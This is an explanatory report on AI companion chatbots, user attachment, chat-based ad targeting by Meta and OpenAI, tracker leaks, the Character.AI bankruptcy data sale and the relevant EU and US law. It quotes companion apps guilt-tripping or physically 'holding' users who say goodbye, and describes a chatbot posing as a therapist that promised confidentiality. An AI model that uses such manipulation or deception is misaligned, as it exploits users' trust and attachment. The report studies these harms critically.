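Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues found that a third of their British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used general assistants such as ChatGPT. Users of dedicated companion apps often form a stronger bond. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), earlier research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

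People who come to see a chatbot as a companion don't always set out to find one. Only 11.8% of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with their chatbots. Users with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and more willing to disclose things about themselves.

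People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot. But more intensive use in general went with higher well-being. These findings come from a single survey, so they can't show whether using a companion lowers well-being or people who are already unhappy are more likely to seek one. The second explanation probably accounts for at least some of the link, given who seeks companionship.

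Loneliness alone doesn't predict attachment very well. In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 companion users. Lonelier users reported more intimacy with their companions if they tended to avoid closeness in relationships, but less if they were comfortable with it. Older users reported more intimacy even when they were not especially lonely. This too is a correlation, but it suggests that an operator looking for its most attached users couldn't simply target the loneliest.

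If companions make people easier to influence, the effect may be worst for people who have few others to consult. Akbulut and colleagues found that after five days of advice from a chatbot, participants felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend or an expert. Someone who asks only her companion about the hiking boots won't hear from a friend who owns a pair and dislikes them.

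### Chatbots that resemble their users

An operator might also try to win trust by giving a companion the user's own personality or opinions. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) tested both in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They had 1,000 British adults discuss a proposal, such as higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They randomly made the chatbot extraverted or introverted, and for or against the proposal.

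Matching the chatbot's personality to the user's did not increase trust. Introverts and extraverts trusted the extraverted chatbot equally, and introverts trusted the introverted one less than extraverts did, perhaps because an introverted user and an introverted chatbot had trouble keeping a conversation going. This matching differs from that of the personality-matched ads on Facebook because the chatbot itself resembled the user, and an introvert who likes a quiet advertisement may not want a quiet companion.

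In this experiment, people trusted a chatbot more when it shared their opinions. They also found it warmer, more competent and more persuasive, but their opinions changed more after they talked with one that disagreed with them.

Part of this difference arises because a chatbot that shares someone's opinion has less room to move her toward it, although only 3% of participants had already reached the end of the scale. Chance may also play a part. Someone who happens to give an unusually strong answer the first time will tend to give a milder one the second time, which looks like persuasion if she talked to an opponent in between and like a failure to persuade if she talked to an ally.

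The experiment therefore doesn't refute the link between trust and influence. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites research in which trust predicts both attitude change and willingness to act on advice. The worrying case is a companion that agrees with its user for months and then disagrees about one thing its operator cares about. Eder and colleagues could not test this because each of their chatbots either agreed or disagreed from the start. Their results are another reason to be wary of ad studies that relied on ratings of persuasiveness.

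### Emotional pressure at the goodbye

The clearest evidence that companion apps influence what users do comes from what happens when users try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share could exceed half among the longest conversations.

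They then audited six popular companion apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. The apps were real but the users were not. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a ready-made farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
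| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, would lower it to 31.2%. Both figures are shares of farewells, not of all conversations. If users of the five apps said goodbye as often as people did in the three sets of real conversations, they would get such a reply in roughly 4% to 9% of their chats.

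The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies made the chatbot sound hurt or needy, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. Some described physically holding the user back. The audit can't establish whether companies exploit farewells deliberately. De Freitas and colleagues think that some do, and the companies earn more when people stay. But on three of the apps, the replies came from popular characters, and a character written as a possessive boyfriend would probably object to a goodbye without any instruction from the company.

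To find out whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Participants then had to send a farewell, and Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies copied from the audit. After that, they could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes:

| Jessie's reply | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
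|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |

All five replies kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues report that they increased engagement by up to 14 times, a multiple that is large mainly because people who got a polite goodbye hardly ever wrote again. The most effective reply kept people 82 seconds longer than the polite one.

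The promise of one more thing kept participants talking by making them curious. The other replies made some people angry enough to write back, which increased the number of messages but not the time they spent. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why participants stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied, and three quarters of these participants had repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it. One offered to talk again after eight that evening, although Jessie had just refused to let go of their arm.

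A second experiment bears directly on the intimacy argument. The researchers had 1,160 people spend either 5 or 15 minutes with the companion before saying goodbye, and the promise of one more thing worked equally well after both. The tactic worked on people who had barely used the companion, so it doesn't need a relationship. But the experiment didn't test longer relationships, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt might work better on someone who has used a companion for a year.

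These experiments show influence over leaving a chat, not over purchases or votes. The pressure was meant only to keep people talking, and staying another minute and a half takes little effort, so people may give in to pressure that they would resist if money were at stake. Still, all of these users had just said they wanted to leave, so this is the closest thing so far to evidence for the fourth claim.

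### Reasons to expect less influence, or better influence

Users may resent being sold to. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites research by Farmer and Harding in which obvious signs of a profit motive could lower what people would pay for products an AI recommended. Companion users might react more strongly, because a sales pitch from a supposed friend can feel like a betrayal.

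De Freitas and colleagues found a similar backlash when they showed 1,137 people a single farewell exchange and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the needy reply and 74 after the reply in which the companion grabbed the user's arm. It was only 43 after the promise of one more thing, the tactic that kept people longest. That tactic didn't detectably increase people's intention to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Resentment may therefore protect users from clumsy selling but do little against subtle selling. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary of the research, adds that people who sense a manipulative motive are less likely to stay out of curiosity, so suspicion does give them some protection.

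Companions also help some lonely people. Ciriello and colleagues cite a study in which a week with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with another person did. But in a trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with warm chatbots ended the month in no better emotional or social health than people with cold ones. The two results are compatible, since Kirk's participants came from the general population and everyone in the trial had a chatbot. Benefiting from a companion doesn't make a user harder to influence, and may be why the user keeps coming back. But because some users do benefit, a rule that drove companions off the market would harm some of the people it was meant to protect.

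A trusted adviser can also correct mistakes. Eder and colleagues mention earlier research in which conversations with an AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Someone who distrusts doctors and newspapers might listen to a companion that told her a supplement didn't work. Whatever makes her listen could also help the companion sell her the supplement, so the danger depends heavily on what the operator wants. But users trust a chatbot less when it contradicts them, so a company that depends on keeping them happy has a reason to avoid unwelcome corrections.

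People don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment that measured persuasion or buying within an established companion relationship. Participants in the persuasion trials had no existing relationship with the AI. The month-long trials measured attachment and well-being but included no attempt to change opinions or sell anything. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* covered a single shopping session and lists repeated interaction as something it could not test.

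To answer this question, researchers could recruit people who have used the same AI companion for at least three months. Participants would first say what they need from headphones as part of a longer survey, so the researchers would know which of several similarly priced pairs suits each person best. A week later, each participant would get $30 to spend on one of the pairs, and an adviser would recommend one that suits them less well. The researchers would randomly choose whether the adviser was the participant's own companion, an unfamiliar chatbot with the companion's memory of them, or an unfamiliar chatbot with no memory of them. All three would run on the same language model.

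Suppose the results came out like this (the figures are invented):

| Adviser | Bought the worse headphones |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar chatbot, no memory | 20% |
| Unfamiliar chatbot, same memory | 22% |
| The person's own companion | 30% |

Memory would account for 2 percentage points and the relationship for 8. The trial would need about 470 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point difference, and about 6,500 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the 2-point difference.

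Some participants should instead receive a recommendation for the best pair. If companions promoted the better choice just as effectively, the relationship would be making people more receptive to advice in general, including advice that helps them. Others should learn that the manufacturer is paying for the recommendation, which would show whether attachment persists when the sales motive is obvious. However, an unfamiliar chatbot that knows someone's secrets may unsettle her. This would make that chatbot less persuasive and make the relationship with the companion seem more powerful than it is.

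Such a trial needs a companion company's cooperation, because only the company has both the users and their chat histories. Independent researchers could get a rougher answer by adding the headphones to the last day of a trial like Kirk's. With about 720 people finishing in each of the warm and cold groups, it could detect a rise in bad purchases from 20% to 26%. It would also show that the chatbot's warmth had caused the difference, which a trial of existing users can't do. But four weeks of short weekday chats probably create a much weaker bond than the ones that worry Muldoon.

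## How companies use chatbot conversations and what the law allows

Companies already use chatbot conversations to sell things. Meta draws on people's chats with its AI when it chooses ads for Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI shows ads inside ChatGPT. People also turn to these general assistants for company and emotional support, though neither is mainly a companion. Outsiders know about these practices mainly from the companies' own policies, which a few independent tests have partly checked.

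### Meta AI chats and ads on Instagram

On 16 December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to personalise ads on Facebook and Instagram. Fortune (2025) reported beforehand that users would not be able to opt out, although earlier conversations would not be used. Meta left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, at least at first. By contrast, when LinkedIn extended its use of members' data for AI training and advertising to the EU, the UK and several other places, it let members there opt out, according to Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*.

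Naidu (2025) notes in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Instagram's revised privacy policy covers both what users tell Meta AI about themselves and what other people tell it about them. If a man asks the chatbot how to comfort a friend after her divorce, Meta may learn about the divorce even if the friend has never used Meta AI. The policy lets Meta use information from across its products to personalise ads, but it is unclear how often such second-hand details affect which ads someone sees.

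Meta said it would not personalise ads using conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, according to afaqs!'s *Meta to use AI chat data from 1 billion+ users*. Meta also said it would combine data only from accounts that a user had linked, so chats on an unlinked WhatsApp account would not affect her Instagram ads. The excluded subjects do not include personality or loneliness. A user who tells Meta AI that she dreads parties reveals a good deal about her extraversion without mentioning any excluded subject. None of these reports on the policy mentions personality scores, but Meta's delivery system learns on its own who responds to which ads, and chats give it more data to learn from.

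### How OpenAI chooses ads for ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, and the company was opening ad sales in Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa. The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers for people on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, and Free users can turn ads off if they accept a lower message limit.

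OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains how ChatGPT picks an ad. The system uses the current conversation, the ad and the web page behind it, and what the advertiser has asked for. If the user has left personalisation on, it may also use her earlier chats, ChatGPT's saved memories of her, and the ads she has clicked or hidden. When several ads qualify, the choice depends on their relevance and the advertisers' bids. In OpenAI's example, someone researching recipes may see an ad for meal kits.

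Advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks, never the chats. They describe the conversations they want in "context hints", which guide the system without binding it. This arrangement closely resembles the one in the 2017 Facebook experiments and shares the weakness that Matz and her co-authors pointed out. An advertiser who asks for conversations about debt can guess that anyone who arrives through the ad was discussing debt, although the guess is less reliable because the hints aren't binding.

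In October 2026 the technology news site 404 Media tested ChatGPT's ad system by buying two ads. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reports that both ads warned users that ChatGPT wasn't private and that OpenAI hired people to read their chats. In its context hints, the site asked to reach people discussing privacy or current technology. The test confirmed that an outsider could buy ads this way and could also ask to reach particular people by email address, phone number or Android advertising identifier. It could not show how much weight the system gives to a user's memories or past chats, because only OpenAI can see that.

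### What advertisers can upload

The lists work like the ones Meta accepts. An advertiser uploads its customers' details, OpenAI matches them with ChatGPT accounts, and the advertiser can show an ad only to those people, exclude them, or bid up to ten times as much to reach them. According to *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched users for targeting but accepts shorter lists for excluding people. The advertiser can't see who matched, and OpenAI says it usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours.

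This gives the tea firm another way to use its personality quiz. If it counts half the quiz-takers as introverts, and 60% of their addresses match ChatGPT accounts, it needs about 83,000 quiz-takers to get 25,000 matched introverts (25,000 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6)). A large retailer could manage that, but a small firm probably couldn't.

OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) require that the data in the lists be the advertiser's own, not bought from a data broker, and that the people listed have given any consent the law requires. Advertisers may not upload data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation, financial distress or several other sensitive matters. Cambridge Analytica's voter records, which combined purchased consumer files with estimates of party support, would have broken the rules on both purchased data and political opinions. The terms do not name personality among the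 forbidden categories, though they also bar unspecified "other sensitive categories". Advertisers also may not use the audience tools to infer "sensitive or other information about any person".

OpenAI will have trouble enforcing some of this. A file of email addresses looks the same whether an advertiser chose the names by postcode or by neuroticism score, so OpenAI depends heavily on what advertisers tell it. Users may also misunderstand what the system does. *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads use "information that stays within ChatGPT", and mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" only briefly elsewhere. Someone who read only the first statement would not expect a shop's customer list to affect which ads she sees.

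### Limits on ads in personal conversations

The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bars ads from conversations that show emotional dependence on ChatGPT, including "exclusive attachment or displacement of human support", and from those involving grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious money trouble or a sensitive health condition. It also bans all political ads, and allows no ads in conversations that advocate for a candidate or policy. As written, these limits would rule out the kind of advertising that Facebook allegedly offered in 2017, which targeted teenagers when they felt worthless or worried about their bodies.

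The limits depend on software recognising a vulnerable moment, and a passing reference to one doesn't necessarily block an ad. They also cover only where an ad appears, not what the system knows when it picks one. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT on Monday that she has been lonely since her divorce, and on Friday asks for a recipe that serves one. ChatGPT should show no ads in Monday's conversation but can show them in Friday's. If she has left personalisation on, *Ads in ChatGPT* does not rule out using Monday's conversation to help choose those ads. OpenAI could rule this out by promising to ignore sensitive chats when it selects ads, as Meta did for its own list of subjects.

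Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or in Switzerland, and OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid using customer lists there. Europeans can still see ads related to the conversation they are having.

OpenAI's software can also write the ads. Under the terms published on 10 November, it may adapt an advertiser's material by "dynamically tailoring" it to the context of a user's interaction. Advertisers can turn this off, and they may not set it up to reveal or imply access to private information about the user. The tea firm had to write its two versions in advance and guess who should see each. A system that rewords an ad to suit the conversation could produce the quiet version for someone planning an evening at home without estimating her personality. It is unclear whether that would sell more tea than one good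 ad for everyone, and the experiments with written messages left the same question unsettled.

### Chatbots that sell and agents that buy

In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it was testing Sponsored Agents, chatbots that speak for a business and open when someone clicks its ad. In November, it extended the idea to Business Agents in *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, starting with eligible online shops and services in the United States. OpenAI says a business sees only the messages a user sends to it directly, and that advertisers cannot alter ChatGPT's own answers.

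Unlike a banner, these agents can answer a reader's objection, for example by telling someone who thinks the tea is too expensive how many cups a packet makes. Some of the persuasion trials suggest this could help. But a user who opens a Business Agent knows she is talking to a seller. She hasn't spent a year of evenings talking to it, and she can discount its advice as she would a shop assistant's.

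Other agents act for the user. According to a December 2026 Fortune report, OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched Dots in September and opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promotes its rival agent, Muse, as one that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas".

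When an AI agent does the buying, a seller can make a sale by influencing the agent, without persuading the user of anything. If a user tells her agent to order some decent tea for under $20, she may never see the alternatives. The agent's operator could favour companies that pay it, or a seller could write its product page so that agents are more likely to choose the product. The user's inferred profile might matter too, because if it suggests she rarely returns things, the agent could pick the second-best option with little risk that she sends it back. These possibilities follow from how the products work, but none of the evidence about Dots or Muse described here shows that they happen.

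### What reaches outside trackers

Parts of a conversation can also reach companies the user has never heard of. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, most of them at the IMDEA Networks research institute in Madrid, studied nine well-known chatbot services. They tested all nine websites and the eight available Android apps by inspecting the software and watching what data it sent while running. They also varied the cookie choices, subscription plans and privacy settings to see what difference these made.

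Every chatbot service included at least one outside advertising or tracking tool, and the researchers counted 44 outside organisations in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed material from conversations to outsiders, including titles, prompts, screenshots and the web addresses of individual chats. This material was often sent with a persistent identifier, which lets the recipient link it to the same user over time.

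Even a title can reveal a lot, because chatbot services usually generate one that sums up the chat, such as "Coping after a miscarriage". The address can reveal more. Several services had conversation links that anyone could open without logging in, so a company whose tracker recorded the address could read the whole conversation.

Some trackers started only after the user accepted non-essential cookies, so refusing those cookies kept these trackers out. But refusing cookies can't protect a conversation whose link is open to anyone, so a user would also need to check the sharing settings.

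Oliveira and colleagues established what data left the services, but not what the recipients did with it. Companies install outside software to count visits and find faults as well as to target ads, and a tracking company may never read the prompts it receives. The study therefore shows that chats are less confidential than most users probably assume, without showing that anyone has built personality profiles from the leaked material.

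### The sale of Character.AI

A company's records can also be sold when it fails. Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that these assets included users' locations, internet addresses, risk scores and chat logs. The logs are highly personal, since most of the Character.AI sessions that Zhang and colleagues studied involved emotional or social support.

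On 27 October the U.S. Trustee, who supervises bankruptcies for the Justice Department, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on what data Character.AI could sell and under what conditions. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that 39 states and Washington, D.C. made the same request, and that the company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer.

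The reply had strong support in American bankruptcy law. A bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids passing personal data to outsiders generally needs an ombudsman's review and the court's approval before it can sell that data. If the policy permits the transfer, that requirement doesn't apply. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not insist on one.

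Few users read privacy policies, and chatbots told some users something quite different. The attorneys general told the court about a Character.AI chatbot that had posed as a therapist when two consumer groups tested it. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes its assurance that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." People decide how much to confide during the conversation, when the policy isn't in front of them, though the company would presumably argue that an invented character's promise doesn't bind it.

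By late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to block the sale. They said the records covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had made an opening bid of $10 million for the app and its user data. Character.AI submitted the bid to the court one day after the bidder was formed, and tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that Character.AI reveal the backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors.

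Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December. Its bid was worth over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company statement. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports only the cash portion, $24.7 million. Disney bought a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and certain legal claims for $20 million. The $32 million covered the brand, the apps and the AI models as well as the data, but even if all of it had been for the data, it would come to about $1.50 per American account.

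The court is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month. If the judge approves, adults' accounts and chat histories will go to Smirks and Pangs, which says it will keep running the service and maintain its privacy standards. Character.AI objects to reports that it is selling data to a data buyer, and points out that users need their histories to continue with their characters. Both descriptions are fair, because the new owner will run the same service and also hold millions of private conversations that people began with a different company.

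The company says that no under-18s' accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. Harrison Dupré's December article describes minors' data as part of what is for sale, but the company's statement is the better guide to the final terms. The statement leaves out what will happen to the minors' records instead, and a 15-year-old who told Character.AI she was 20 may be counted as an adult. Jones also objects that the company may have built its models with data it had no right to collect. Leaving a child's account out of the sale does not remove whatever a model learned from her chats.

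### Which practices are documented

The best-documented practice is choosing ads based on what people discuss with chatbots. Meta and OpenAI acknowledge it, and 404 Media used it. Showing tent ads to a user who asks about tents is an old form of advertising that uses a new source of data.

Tests of language models on chat histories and in interviews showed that psychological profiling from chats is technically possible. But neither OpenAI's rules for advertisers nor the published accounts of Meta's change describe a score for personality or mood. Advertisers could bring their own scores to ChatGPT through customer lists, and a delivery system that predicts clicks could start treating introverts differently without anyone intending it. Such unintended targeting would be hard to document from outside, so the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring.

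Business Agents are chatbots that openly sell for businesses. There is no documented case of a companion chatbot using a long relationship with a user to sell on its operator's behalf. The closest evidence is that some companion apps put emotional pressure on users who try to leave.

### The main laws

Five measures bear most directly on these practices:

| Measure | Start | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
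| EU Digital Services Act | February 2024 for most platforms | Bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data, and all profiled ads to known minors |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2025 | Bans AI that manipulates people into significantly harmful decisions |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | September 2025 | Makes seven companies supply information about companion chatbots |
| EU political advertising regulation | October 2025 | Restricts the use of personal data to target political ads |
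| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | Requires disclosure, suicide protocols and protections for minors |

Legislators and regulators were active in this field throughout 2026, so some details may have changed since these dates. None of the five deals specifically with psychological targeting, but three cases show how much of it they cover.

### A personality-matched ad

In the first case, the tea firm shows its quiet ad to Instagram users whose interests suggest that they are introverted. The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, as defined in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Sensitive data covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, and genetic and biometric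 data. This list closely resembles the subjects Meta excluded from its use of chats. It doesn't include introversion, so the Act does not forbid the ad.

Other traits are harder to classify. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation can count as sensitive. By the same reasoning, a high neuroticism score might count as health data if an advertiser used it to find people with anxiety disorders, and openness might count as political data if a campaign used it to find liberals. An advertiser who used either score to sell tea would have a better defence, but there is no clear line between the two uses because the score is the same in both.

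The Act also requires platforms to tell users the main reasons why they are seeing an ad. Here, the label might tell a woman that she saw the ad because of her interest in Stargate, since that is what the tea firm selected. This would be true but unhelpful, because it would leave out the firm's belief that Stargate fans are introverted, which only the firm knows about. Even if the label did mention introversion, the tests of warnings suggest it might not make the ad much less persuasive.

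The GDPR gives Europeans more protection than the Digital Services Act does in this case. Estimating someone's personality from her data is profiling, so a company needs a legal basis for it, and she can object at any time to profiling for direct marketing. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice made it very difficult for a platform to justify personalised advertising without users' consent. That may help explain why Meta and OpenAI held back personalised advertising based on chats in Europe.

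The rules fit chatbots less well than social media. The Digital Services Act's advertising bans apply to online platforms, meaning services that store what users supply and spread it to the public. A chatbot that only holds private conversations does not obviously qualify. Character.AI is more likely to qualify than a plain assistant because its users publish characters for others to talk to. The Act could therefore cover an ad on Instagram but not the same ad in a chatbot, although the GDPR would apply in both places.

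The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the ad would usually be legal there if it was truthful. California comes closest to addressing the profile itself. Its privacy law counts inferences about a person's "psychological trends" and "predispositions" as personal information. People can ask to see this information and can stop a company from selling it or sharing it for certain kinds of advertising. This right to opt out mainly covers data that passes between companies. It gives less protection when a company learns someone's habits from its own chatbot and uses them to choose ads on its own service.

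### A political ad aimed at an inferred trait

In the second case, a party shows an ad about crime to people whose online behaviour suggests they worry a lot. The EU's political advertising regulation sets three conditions for using personal data this way online. The organisation that controls the data must have collected it from the person herself. She must have explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising, so general agreement to personalised ads is not enough. And the targeting may not involve profiling with sensitive data, even if she consents. The regulation also protects people who are more than a year below voting age.

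Kogan's method would fail the first two conditions for nearly everyone in his data, since it relied on friends who had never used his app. A party that ran an honest personality quiz and asked its users for the right consent might pass. It is less clear whether a trait estimated from Likes would qualify, because the person supplied the Likes but not the estimate, though a company could argue that the condition covers both.

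Before the regulation took effect, the largest platforms decided to stop carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply. Google announced its decision in November 2024, and Meta announced the same in July 2025 and called the requirements unworkable. A party therefore can't buy the crime ad on Facebook or Instagram in the EU, whether the ad targets worriers or is shown to everyone. The platforms went further than the regulation required, because they also stopped carrying untargeted political ads, which small parties had used to reach voters cheaply.

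Political parties can still post unpaid videos. Platforms choose who sees these largely by predicting who will watch or react, so a frightening video about crime may well reach the people who worry most. The party could reach much the same viewers as a targeted ad would, without having inferred profiles or paying for targeting.

The regulation covers messages from political actors, and other messages designed to influence a vote, usually where someone pays for them or an organised campaign spreads them. A party's own chatbot would be covered. It is less clear whether the regulation would apply if a company trained a general chatbot to favour one candidate without being paid to. OpenAI bans political ads in ChatGPT everywhere, but the company can change that policy.

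American law on political advertising deals mostly with who paid for an ad. Federal rules require many paid online political ads to name their sponsor, but no federal law forbids campaigns from choosing their audience by personality. The authorities that fined or sued Facebook over Cambridge Analytica relied on privacy and disclosure law, so a campaign that profiled voters with properly obtained data would avoid most of those complaints.

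### A companion that urges a purchase

In the last case, a companion that has talked with a lonely user every evening for a year suggests that she buy a particular brand of tea. The tea's maker pays the operator for each sale, and the user doesn't know this.

The AI Act's ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. The decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A secretly paid recommendation may well be deceptive, but buying a few packets of tea is not significant harm. The ban would be much more likely to cover a companion that talked its user into emptying her savings account. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

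A regulator would also have to show that the companion changed what she bought. The missing headphones experiment would test this for companions in general, but it is harder to show for one person. The Act separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It doesn't name loneliness, and this ban also requires significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, common and lawful advertising practices should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

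Older consumer law is a better fit. A 2005 EU directive forbids companies from hiding the commercial purpose of what they tell consumers, or using a position of power to pressure them. Such a practice is banned if it would probably lead an average consumer to make a purchase they would not otherwise have made, even if it causes no significant harm. The directive also makes allowance for especially vulnerable groups. The operator's secret commission would be hard to defend under these rules. If the companion had disclosed the commission and then said it would be sad if the user didn't buy the tea, the case would depend on what counts as pressure, which courts have had little chance to decide for chatbots.

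California's and New York's companion laws would hardly affect the sale, because neither restricts advertising, the use of private disclosures for selling, or appeals to guilt. California requires operators to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the companion must remind her at least every three hours that it isn't human and that she should take a break, and the operator must take steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit material for her. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. New York's law also focuses on suicide and on reminders that the companion isn't human.

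The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act under its general power against unfair or deceptive business practices, which has long covered paid recommendations that look independent. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run companion chatbots, with particular attention to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement and how they use or share what people disclose in conversation.

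The answers could show whether any of these companies has used users' attachment to sell things, which outsiders can't learn from the companies' policies. But the FTC demanded the information under its power to study an industry, and such a study need not lead to charges. It can also take years. The FTC ordered social media and video companies to hand over similar information in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

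Purchasing agents fit these laws even less well. Most consumer protection depends on whether a company distorted a person's decision. If the lonely user had told an agent to keep her supplied with tea, and it chose the brand that paid its operator, she would have made no decision about the brand that could be distorted. A court could still treat the undisclosed payment as deception about the agent's service, since she presumably expected it to choose for her benefit.
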